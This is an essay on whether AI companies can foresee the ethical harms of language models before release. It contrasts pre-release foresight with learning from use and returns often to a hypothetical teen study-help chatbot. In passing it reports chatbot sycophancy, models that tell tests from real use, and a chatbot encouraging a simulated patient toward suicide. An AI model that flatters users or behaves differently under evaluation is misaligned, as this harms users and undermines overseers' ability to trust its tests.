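# Can the ethical risks of large language models be anticipated? Foresight and hindsight in AI companies

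## What it means to anticipate a harm before release

Anticipating the ethical risks of a large language model means working out how it might hurt people before its release, while there is still time to change or stop it. AI companies do some of this work before every release. They also learn from complaints, usage data and outside tests afterwards, and can often fix a fault within days. Critics say that companies rely too heavily on these fixes, and that anyone who had looked could have foreseen many of the harms. Companies reply that some problems only appear once large numbers of people use a model. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as foreseeing a harm, which is hard to judge without knowing how companies build and release these systems.

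### One model, many uses

A large language model is a program that writes text a small piece at a time. It uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for each possible next word, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a 2025 engineering report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that the software typically ignores the least likely words, those in the last 1% or 0.1% of the probability, and picks from the rest. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can get different answers when it is asked again. A harmful answer therefore usually appears only some of the time, and a tester who asks once may well miss it.

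The probabilities come from training. Developers start with a base model that has learned from a very large body of text, then shape its behaviour through further training, called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training for ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or older models. It then answers many prompts, reward signals score the answers, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reward correctness or safety, and others reward whatever users like. Because nobody writes a rule for each situation, developers can't look up in advance what the model will do in a new one.

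This procedure does not tie a model to one job. Anthropic offers Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, where other firms can build their own products on it, and the users of those products find further uses. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, 54% had used chatbots for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had become more common over the previous year, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

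Suppose a company builds a chatbot on top of a general model to help teenagers with algebra and essay plans. Some pupils will also talk to it about exam panic, quarrels with friends and loneliness, because it is available and responds.

### From training to rollback

A harm is easiest to deal with before any training, when the product team (the engineers, designers and managers who build and ship a product) is still deciding what to make. At this point, the team can decide in one meeting to close the study-help chatbot at ten in the evening. Once training has begun, developers can notice unwanted behaviour in the half-finished model and change the examples or the reward signals. No user has been harmed yet, but computing time and delay are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 the company paused one kind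 of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards.

Pre-release evaluation comes next, and covers any test of a model's behaviour before the public can use it. OpenAI's 2025 account lists several kinds. Automated question sets score the model on mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff talk to it at length and judge whether anything feels wrong. Safety tests check it against a minimum standard, and for the most advanced models, "red teams" inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behaviour. At that time, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though the company also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. The focus on malicious users matters for the study-help chatbot because the person it is most likely to harm is a pupil with no bad intentions.

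After a bad result at this stage, a company may train the model further, delay its launch, or add protections around it. Based on its assessments of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic decided to release the model with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this internal deployment as a separate stage with its own tests and monitoring.

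After that, a company may try the model on a small share of users. In an A/B test, some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares their ratings (thumbs-up or thumbs-down), preferences and patterns of use. Anthropic releases changes to small "canary" groups for the same reason, and a small group is easy to move back to the old version. But these are real users, so harm is now possible. A thumbs-up also shows only that someone liked an answer, and a lonely pupil may like one that is bad for him.

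Then the company launches, watches and repairs. This approach is attractive because repairs can be quick. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them at the expense of truth or their own welfare. The company completed the release on a Friday and monitored early use over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. A year later Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding assistant to make the answers shorter. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. While investigating users' complaints about quality, the company ran a broader set of tests, which showed a 3% drop. It removed the line four days after releasing it, according to Anthropic's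 *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

Companies can't repair a harm until they notice it, and that sometimes takes a while. On 5 August 2025 a fault at Anthropic began sending 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. The first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of that model's requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, a month after the fault began. This fault reduced quality, and programmers who depend on a tool complain loudly when it gets worse, but a teenager who takes bad advice from a model may tell no one. Companies would therefore probably notice an ethical harm more slowly than their record on bugs suggests. A rollback also does nothing for the people already hurt. Some critics use the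 term "ethical debt" for the later consequences of ignoring social harms during design, which usually fall on people other than those who ignored them.

Outsiders can also notice problems. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a real product similar to the invented one, with a focus on learning, stronger protections and more controls for parents. Seven weeks later, the group Common Sense Media called it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas during extensive tests (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI plainly had harm to teenagers in mind when it built the product, but outside testers still found failures after the launch.

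### Harm, risk and incident

A failed test is not yet an injury, and the standard definitions keep the two apart. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote the definitions that the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, has proposed for its member countries. Their list of harms takes in:

- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
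- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- damage to property, communities or the environment

Risk combines the probability of a harmful event with the severity of its consequences. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. Perset and Aranda classify events that could plausibly have led to such a harm but did not, including near misses, as hazards. For questions about foresight, it is more useful to define an incident more loosely, as a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, because people can learn much the same lesson from a near miss as from an injury.

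Two of the OECD's clarifications apply to the study-help chatbot: health includes mental health, and "use" includes uses outside the intended purpose. A company therefore isn't exempt from the definition because it built the product for algebra. However, *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article about the same definitions, notes that psychological harms may be harder to quantify than, say, financial losses. That would also make them harder to forecast.

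Foresight here means identifying possible harms before release, early enough to change or stop the product. A warning that reaches the product team the evening before launch, when nobody will move the date, does not count. The alternative, rapid hindsight, is to release the product, watch for harm and repair it quickly.

### The two positions

One side holds that developers have a duty to anticipate harms and often fail to do so. In the Computing Community Consortium's *Addressing Harms* (2024), a task force of computing researchers argues that incentives lead companies to avoid looking for harms, so that many bad effects are "willfully unforeseen", and that people are responsible for what they should have foreseen as well as for what they did. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, says that "we can't anticipate everything" serves as an excuse for anticipating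 nothing, in *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, an essay for CASMI, the university's centre on the safety of machine intelligence. Competition Policy International's *Computer Scientists Can't Treat Social and Ethical Impacts as an Afterthought* reports a warning from an advisory committee to the US National Academies that it is far easier to design a technology properly at the start than to fix it later.

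The other side holds that many problems are better discovered through use. "We can't predict every issue," OpenAI wrote after the sycophancy episode. On this view, companies should test rigorously for the severe dangers they already know about, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but find subtler problems through real-world use and fix them quickly. Releasing successive models in steps to learn this way is called iterative deployment.

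Hammond concedes that his methods will not uncover every harm. OpenAI tests before release and promised to test more. They disagree about how much a company can know in advance, and "know" can mean several different things.

### Four levels of anticipation

For the study-help chatbot they look like this.

1. Naming a kind of harm: "It may give bad advice."
2. Tying the harm to a particular product and group of people: "It may encourage a distressed pupil, alone at night, to act on a dangerous idea."
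3. Estimating how often the harm will occur: "This will happen in about 3 in 100,000 conversations."
4. Acting on the estimate: the company delays the launch until it has brought the rate down.

Level one, naming a possible harm, takes little effort. "It may give bad advice" is true of every chatbot, and a long enough list of possible harms will contain nearly anything that later goes wrong. Such a list gives the product team almost nothing to act on.

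Level two gives them something to test and something to change, but reaching it requires knowing how people behave, for example that pupils will still be typing at one in the morning, when no adult is awake. The Computing Community Consortium notes that affected communities often easily see harms that a technology's makers miss, and a school counsellor might reach level two quickly in this case. Other cases are harder because the harm results from people changing their behaviour. The task force's example is the self-driving car, which may use less energy per mile but still raise emissions if people travel more miles. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* objects on similar grounds to forecasts based only on a technology's internal properties, since people repurpose new technologies in "varied and unpredictable ways".

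Level three needs measurement, which is difficult when a harm is rare. Suppose the company tries the chatbot on a small group who hold 10,000 conversations. If the true rate is 3 in 100,000, there is about a 74% chance that none of those conversations goes wrong in this way. After launch, pupils hold a million conversations a week, and about thirty of them go wrong.

Companies have begun to forecast such harms through deployment simulation, in which a developer replays past conversations with an unreleased model and counts the bad replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a forecast of the thirty weekly cases would fall between twenty and forty-five, which is accurate enough to base a decision on. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure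 behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If each study-help conversation contains ten replies and only one of them does the damage, then 3 in 100,000 conversations is 3 in a million replies, which is below that threshold. A new product for teenagers also has no past conversations of its own to replay.

Level four is a decision that cannot be settled by measurement alone. One manager might find thirty cases a week intolerable, while another might accept them for the sake of a useful tutor. Severity matters as much as the count, since the chatbot may get algebra wrong a thousand times as often and do far less damage. Companies do sometimes decide against a release, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it abandoned one it had planned, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). A company does not always have to wait for level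 three, either. If it is worried and willing to lose some traffic, it can shut the chatbot at night without any estimate.

Suppose the company launches on schedule and a pupil comes to harm in March. The parents say the harm was foreseeable, citing years of published warnings that chatbots give bad advice. The company says it was not, because none of its tests showed the problem and nobody could have told it the rate. The parents are right about level one, and the company may be right about level three. At level two, the question is whether anyone asked a pupil or a counsellor how teenagers would really use the product. If nobody did, the company can truthfully say it didn't know, but that is a poor defence. If the figure of 3 in 100,000 turns out to have been in a slide deck in January, the failure was at level four, and better forecasting would not have helped.

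Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable after it has happened than it was before, makes these levels harder to tell apart. Once people know about the pupil and the hour, an old warning about "bad advice" starts to read as though it had mentioned them. Readers can guard against this by going back to the warning, checking its date, and seeing which level it had reached.

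## The arguments for foresight and for learning from use

The two sides differ over who should carry the risk of the harms that a developer misses, as well as over how many it can find. Stripped down, the case for foresight goes like this:

1. Repairing a model does not undo some of the harms it has already done.
2. Developers can identify many of those harms before release, at a cost they can afford.
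3. Developers can change a product more easily before release than after it.
4. People who can prevent serious harm to others at a modest cost ought to do so, especially if those others never agreed to the risk.

Developers therefore ought to look for harms before release, and to act on what they find.

This argument depends on developers being able to find many serious harms in advance, though not all harms. Opponents mostly dispute that assumption.

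### Debts that other people pay

Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, based her version of the argument on "technical debt", programmers' term for the future work a team takes on when it chooses a quick, careless solution now. In a 2023 World Economic Forum essay, *As AI develops rapidly, what is the future ethical cost?*, she contrasted this with ethical debt, whose consequences rarely fall on the people who incur it.

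A team that ships buggy code will spend its own weekends fixing it, so it has some reason to be careful. But if the makers of the study-help chatbot save a week by not talking to any school counsellors, it is a pupil who suffers if something goes wrong. In an earlier interview, CU Boulder's *Intervention! How Ethical Speculation Could Prevent Future Tech Trouble*, Fiesler said that by the time a company sees what its product does in the real world, the harm has happened.

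Fiesler thinks it disingenuous for developers to say that they can't speculate accurately about many of AI's consequences, because there are so many precedents. She partly accepts that nobody can see the future, since AI is "designed to produce the unforeseen". Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay almost immediately in 2016 after it posted misogynist and white supremacist messages. Seven years later, early conversations with the company's Bing chatbot unsettled some users. Outside researchers, not the companies, found racial bias in commercial face-analysis systems and in a medical algorithm applied to about 200 million Americans.

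These precedents are good evidence that developers can predict the kind of harm to expect, but weaker evidence that they can predict how a particular product will cause it. After Tay, Microsoft had ample reason to expect that a chatbot might make vile remarks in public, but Tay was less useful for predicting how a different chatbot would unsettle people in conversation.

A second line of criticism concerns the words people use after technology has caused harm. The designer Bowles, in *From unintended to unconsidered*, takes up WIRED magazine's suggestion to call the bad effects of technology "unconsidered" instead of "unintended". The WIRED article drew heavily on Aza Raskin, who invented the "infinite scroll" that lets people swipe through a page without end. According to WWSG's *Tech leaders can do more to avoid unintended consequences*, Raskin wanted in 2006 to spare readers the interruption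 of clicking for the next page. He later calculated that his invention was wasting the equivalent of more than a million human lifetimes a day. He didn't intend that, but calling the effect "unintended" lets people skip the question of whether he could have considered it.

Bowles also finds it inconsistent that technical teams readily forecast how many users their servers will have to support, but dismiss questions about how those users might be harmed. The comparison is a little unfair, because server load is a count with a long history and social harm usually isn't. Still, a company that orders servers for a million conversations a week has already made half of the estimate it says is impossible. The other half is the share of those conversations that will go wrong.

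Parvin and Pollock (2020) go further in *Unintended by Design*, arguing that "unintended consequences" works as an excuse even when someone has predicted the consequences. In a coffee shop conversation they describe, an enthusiast for "smart cities" praises a control centre that could clear the traffic for ambulances. His companion raises mass surveillance, the risk that hackers could paralyse a city, and the long wait the patient will still face at the hospital. He replies, "There are always unintended consequences," and treats the matter as settled, although she has just told him what the consequences could be.

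Parvin and Pollock trace the phrase "unintended consequences" to a 1936 article by the sociologist Robert Merton, whose title refers to *unanticipated* consequences. The two words mean different things. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor doesn't intend the patient to fall asleep at the wheel, but anticipates the danger and so advises the patient not to drive. When people treat the words as synonyms, they overlook harms that somebody expected and nobody wanted, which are the cases where a company estimated a risk and failed to act on it.

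Merton named three obstacles to anticipation, which call for different remedies. People may not know the facts, in which case research can help. They may reason badly, for instance by assuming that what worked last time will work again. Or they may want the immediate result so much that they don't consider anything else, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". A workshop on possible harms will do little for a team with this third problem. Parvin and Pollock also describe the "angel trick", in which developers claim authority over a narrow technical task and leave the rest to others. The makers of a study-help chatbot do this when they say that late-night use is a matter for parents. The trick is hard to object to because it looks like modesty.

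Parvin and Pollock based the coffee-shop scene on several of their own encounters. It illustrates how the excuse works, but it isn't evidence of how often developers knew of a harm and went ahead. Fiesler is more charitable and thinks many ethical problems arise because technologists don't see the harm, not because they don't care. But she also quotes a Microsoft executive's email about leaving fixable worries until later, which fits the harsher reading. The difference matters because better training would help people who can't see a harm but do little for people who have already seen it.

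### Looking for hazards

Even a developer who wants to look ahead has to decide what to look for, and people have a poor record of predicting how technology will affect society. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who defended "anticipatory ethics" in 2025, concedes this and counts some alarming forecasts about AI and democracy among the failures, so he recommends trying to predict less.

Lazar thinks ethicists should ask which features of a system would make good or bad outcomes more likely once people use it in the world as it is now, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. He calls these features opportunities and hazards. One of his examples is the AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks for its user without supervision. Large platform companies already dominate the economy in which people will use agents, so Lazar expects agents to tend to concentrate power further, though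 he does not say this tendency will outweigh everything else. In the study-help chatbot, the hazard is a sympathetic listener that is available all night. A designer can notice and change that without knowing whether any pupil will come to harm.

Lazar confines this work mainly to what he calls the "technological horizon", the possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI and institutions. This easily includes a teenager using a somewhat better chatbot. It excludes purely hypothetical machines in an unrecognisable society, because speculation about them has few rules and gives people nothing to adjust. He suspects that even AI capable of transforming every part of society lies within the horizon, though he considers this debatable.

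Anticipation is especially worthwhile, in his view, when four conditions hold:

- technical progress is rapid
- little time may pass between a discovery and its use across society
- the best and worst possible outcomes are far apart
- people have some means of influencing the outcome in advance

Few would dispute that language models meet at least three of these. Lazar stresses the last, because developers can shape how a model behaves, whereas an ethicist can do almost nothing about the side effects of a new drug. The speed of adoption is more contentious. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that frontier research usually takes a long time to become useful products. Lazar replies that adoption will be slow in some fields and nearly overnight in others, because companies can send a new model to existing software as an update. Chatbots are surely among the fast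 cases.

Lazar's method avoids failed predictions, partly because its claims are hard to refute. If the claim is only that a feature makes harm more likely, a year without harm does not disprove it. The method is good at linking a harm to a product and a group of people, but it doesn't estimate how often the harm will occur. A team that has listed forty hazards and has time to address only six will want those estimates to decide which six to choose.

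### The case for learning from use

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, OpenAI defended iterative deployment on the grounds that AI will improve gradually. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all mental work, to arrive in a single jump, in which case developers could practise for it only by treating weak systems with more caution than they deserved. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, the present model is the best available guide to the next one, and a developer can study its failures while it is still too weak to do the worst damage. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt and lets people enjoy the benefits sooner.

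OpenAI still sees a need to look ahead. It writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and it foresees models so risky that it would offer them only to trusted users or keep them in secure settings. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's limited internal use of one model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must combine testing with close monitoring and the ability to pause.

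The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had made a more general case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear and recover from them. He preferred resilience where uncertainty is great. Many dangers people imagine never occur, but guarding against them uses up money and attention that would have been useful against the danger nobody imagined. Requiring people to prove that something is safe before they try it, which he called "trial without error", also prevents them from learning what is safe. Andrews similarly concedes that laws and lawsuits that react to harm waste less on insignificant worries because they rest on evidence, though he finds them morally unsatisfying.

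Wildavsky also held that benefits and dangers tend to come together. Closing the study-help chatbot at ten protects a distressed pupil, but it also denies help to a pupil who is struggling with quadratics and has an exam the next morning. People who compile lists of hazards rarely count that second harm. But Wildavsky allowed that anticipation makes sense when a danger is likely and well understood, and the danger of bad advice to teenagers is hardly obscure in 2026.

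Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic made a more technical argument in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They observed that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers make it larger, so its general quality is easy to forecast, but specific abilities can appear abruptly. Their example was three-digit addition in versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got under 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. If a company can't predict which abilities its next model will have, it will struggle to foresee how people might use them.

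Later research has partly explained these jumps. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of them result from all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer is ten symbols long and a model has an independent chance *p* of getting each symbol right, its chance of a perfect answer is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of perfect answers goes from about 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Steady improvement therefore looks like a sudden jump to someone who counts only perfect answers, but tracking *p* would reveal it earlier.

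So a developer who knows which ability to watch can often forecast it better than the 2022 paper suggested. But the work on scoring doesn't address another point Ganguli and colleagues made, that people can type anything into a language model and nobody can list in advance everything they will ask. For ethical harms, this probably matters more than arithmetic does. OpenAI, for example, was surprised to find people bringing deeply personal problems to ChatGPT.

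OpenAI presents its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early model, as an example of outsized caution. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports an objection from Miles Brundage, who worked on that release and later headed the company's policy research. Brundage says that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, which was already iterative deployment, and that this approach was not based on a belief in sudden jumps in AI progress. He fears that the revised history puts the burden of proof on people who raise concerns, requiring them to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger while the company keeps releasing models.

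If Brundage is right, much of the disagreement is about how large the steps should be. "Release in steps" can describe both months of restricted access and an immediate worldwide launch. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the approach works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but he doubted that new AI systems would differ so little from old ones. OpenAI's statement similarly describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

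### Too early and too late

Both camps face a difficulty that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't understand its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they understand the effects, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The later half of this dilemma applies to software too. A company can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon, but the things that become hard to change are mostly outside the software. Suppose the study-help chatbot has been running for two years. Pupils have got used to confiding in it, and their school, noticing fewer appointments, has cut the counsellor's hours. Switching the chatbot off at night would now do some harm of its own.

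Collingridge didn't think that better prediction would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer reversible decisions whose mistakes would show up quickly and be easy to correct. This advice supports learning from use, but only with limits. It favours small trials and products that a company can withdraw. It counts against encouraging people to depend on a product before anyone knows how it affects them, and against publishing a model's parameters, since nobody can recall a file that others have copied. Andrews examines cases from thalidomide to Facebook's news feed and finds that societies often miss the chance to catch bad effects before a technology is introduced, and settle for catching them before it is in wide use.

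Governments face their own form of the problem, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities improve quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm, but those who act too early may entrench measures that don't work. This second risk adds to Collingridge's main worry, which was that a harmful technology would become entrenched.

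Waiting does not reliably produce the evidence either. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent is well documented, but that systematic data on how common or severe these harms are remain limited after several years of real use. Testing before release has also become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Both sides can cite this as support. If tests are less trustworthy, companies need to monitor real use more closely, but they also have less reason to feel safe when they release a model.

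Companies can sometimes act without resolving the dilemma. In 2025 several companies couldn't rule out, from their tests, that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. Nobody had an estimate of how often such help would lead to an attack, but the potential harm was so large that it would have been unreasonable to require one before acting.

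### Why it looked obvious afterwards

Arguments for foresight often start from an incident in which someone was hurt, and conclude that the company should have known because warnings existed. An experiment published in 1975 by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gives good reason to be suspicious of that inference. Participants read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, about which they presumably knew nothing. The war had four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Each of the other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the events in the account.

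Readers who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average. Those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. The figure for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among people who believed the Gurkhas had won. Both groups read the same account, so it can't have pointed clearly to both results. Knowing the outcome also changed which details people considered relevant. When Fischhoff asked others to answer as though they didn't know how the war had ended, they still gave inflated estimates.

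The same thing happens when people judge blame. In a 1995 study by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, participants considered whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those who judged after a flood thought the city had been negligent not to pay for the precautions.

This seriously weakens any claim, made after an incident, that a harm was obvious. But the effect is limited. Knowing the outcome shifted the estimates of Fischhoff's readers by around twenty percentage points, which is not enough to make an unthinkable event seem certain, and his experiments don't imply that harms are unforeseeable. Hindsight also can't have biased an estimate in a document dated before the launch, because the outcome wasn't yet known.

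Hindsight bias is also a problem for rapid hindsight. Engineers who investigate a failure and find its cause obvious tend to think they nearly caught it. They may add a test for that failure and keep trusting the process that missed it. Fischhoff worried that people who feel they knew it all along have little reason to learn from the past.

### The price of a lesson

Learning from use means that some harm occurs before the company can learn from it, and for rare harms the amount can be roughly estimated. If a harm occurs in a fraction *r* of conversations, the chance that *n* conversations pass without it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. For a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, *rn* has to be about 3. At the study-help chatbot's rate of 3 in 100,000, that means 100,000 conversations, of which three will go wrong on average. A rarer harm requires more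 conversations, but the expected number that go wrong is still three. This assumes that the company notices each case. If it notices only one in ten, the expected number is thirty.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the three, or the thirty. When a chatbot gives long-winded answers, refuses harmless questions or makes algebra mistakes that a teacher will correct, the harm is trivial, and months of advance study would be a waste. If it encourages a distressed pupil to act on a dangerous idea, a responsible company can't accept the first few cases as a way of learning about the problem. Other harms fall between these, such as the flattery that OpenAI ended within days with a rollback in 2025.

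Starting with a small group reduces the harm done while learning from use, but it also reduces the chance of detecting that harm at all. Employees are an appealing first group because they know they are taking part in a test, but software engineers in their thirties are a poor sample for learning how a model affects lonely fifteen-year-olds.

The person who takes Andrews's painkiller hears the warning, accepts the risk and gets the relief. Chatbot users often benefit too, but few know that the developer is relying on them to find its mistakes. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described OpenAI's approach to Nolan as "reckless experimenting on the public" and said that no other industry could get away with it. The charge of recklessness is fair where the harm is severe and users don't know they are part of an experiment, but the claim about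 other industries is overstated, since websites and apps experiment on their users all the time.

The harm from learning through use may also be growing. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's major model launches. After resigning, he argued in the *Atlantic* in October 2026 that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Defenders of iterative deployment can accept that some failures are inevitable, because trials that never failed would teach nothing. But their case depends on the failures staying small, and Robinson, who was unusually well placed to judge, expects them to grow.

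*OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that the employee wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. In 2025 the company had also cited aerospace and nuclear power as models for its layered defences. Aviation doesn't fully support either side. Engineers learned much of what they know about safe aircraft by investigating crashes, which is a grim form of learning from use. Yet airlines may not now sell tickets on a new type of aircraft to find out whether it is safe.

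### Prevention and false alarms

It is also hard to tell when foresight has worked, because a predicted harm may fail to occur either because people heeded the warning or because the warning was mistaken. Lazar's chief example is discrimination by machine-learning systems that help to make decisions about people. He says the harm so far has been less severe than a reader of the research might reasonably have feared, and he credits the researchers, who exposed the biases, proposed remedies and argued against using systems that nobody could fix. A sceptic could conclude from the same fact that the researchers exaggerated.

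Fiesler uses biased face analysis and the biased medical algorithm to show that people outside the companies had to find harms after the products were in wide use. Lazar hedges by saying that researchers intervened in advance "or at least early". Some of the successes he describes therefore relied on hindsight from people who didn't work for the companies.

A comparison can sometimes show whether a warning prevented harm or was a false alarm. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, followed up an earlier audit of commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The first audit had found high error rates for darker-skinned women in products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. After its publication, those error rates fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Software from Amazon and a smaller firm, Kairos, which the first audit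 hadn't covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for those two companies, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is much better evidence than an absence of scandals. The fault was real, and the companies named in the first audit were the ones known to have reduced it.

The makers of the study-help chatbot could create similar evidence before launch. They could count how often the unfinished model encourages a simulated distressed pupil, retrain it, and count again. If they just close the chatbot at ten and the year passes without incident, they will never know whether closing it protected anyone or only kept people from their homework.

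## Published warnings compared with recorded incidents

A test of how much people anticipated should compare an old list of predictions with what happened next, to avoid hindsight bias. Two papers from 2021 suit this test well because they focused on language models and came out before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the general public began to use such models.

### Two lists from 2021

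In the earlier paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. People expect fluent text to come from someone who means something by it, so they read meaning into whatever the model produces. Most of the harms in the paper follow from this. Readers absorb stereotypes the model picked up from its training data. They trust fluent but wrong translations, as Israeli police did when they arrested a Palestinian man because software had mistranslated his "good morning" on Facebook as a threat. Extremist groups fill message boards with invented supporters, so that a recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people. The paper also warned that people could extract private information from a model's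 training data, a risk that doesn't depend on fooling anyone.

In *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post about the paper, Bender points out that the team wrote the paper in September and October 2020, when people mostly weren't using language models to generate text. Many of these harms were therefore still hypothetical.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, published a longer list that December. They worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so this warning came from inside the industry. They sorted 21 risks into six areas:

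- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- leaks, or correct guesses, of private and sensitive information
- false or misleading information
- malicious use
- harms from trusting a chatbot too much or treating it as human
- effects on jobs, inequality and the environment

They also labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated". Of the 17 risks outside the first area, they labelled seven as observed, including all three kinds of misinformation. The other ten, including all four malicious uses, were predictions. DeepMind (2021) described every risk on the list as one that its researchers "anticipate", but some had already happened.

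Neither paper estimated how often any harm would occur. So few people were using the products that there was little to base an estimate on. The lists can therefore reach level one (naming a harm) or level two (tying it to a product and a group of people), but not level three.

### How the predictions fared

False information was the easiest risk to name, since GPT-3 was already producing it. The warning was useful because it explained why. Training makes a model favour likely sentences, and a likely sentence can be false, so Weidinger and colleagues did not expect larger models to solve the problem completely. They also argued that a model right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one right half the time, because people come to rely on it.

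In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm after they filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Weidinger and colleagues had listed bad legal advice from language models as a risk, but they had pictured a member of the public, rather than a lawyer, breaking the law or losing money by following it.

The warning about emotional reliance was more impressive, because few people in 2021 had a chatbot capable enough to confide in. Weidinger and colleagues illustrated it with an invented exchange in which an anxious, sad user asks for therapy or a friend, and the system claims to be a fully qualified therapist. They expected language models to make companions and educational assistants seem more human. They suggested people might tell a machine things they would hide from other people for fear of being judged. They noted that a chatbot might encourage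 excessive use if its makers tuned it as others had tuned video recommendations. This warning is close to level two, and the makers of the study-help chatbot could have used it to identify most of their main hazard.

The same passage anticipated the severity of the harm much less well. Its example of psychological harm is disappointment. The paper mentions suicide in other parts, which discuss the information a model gives, and cites a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 that encouraged a fictitious patient to end their life. Weidinger and colleagues didn't connect the two risks and predict that someone who depended on a chatbot for company might be in particular danger from what it said.

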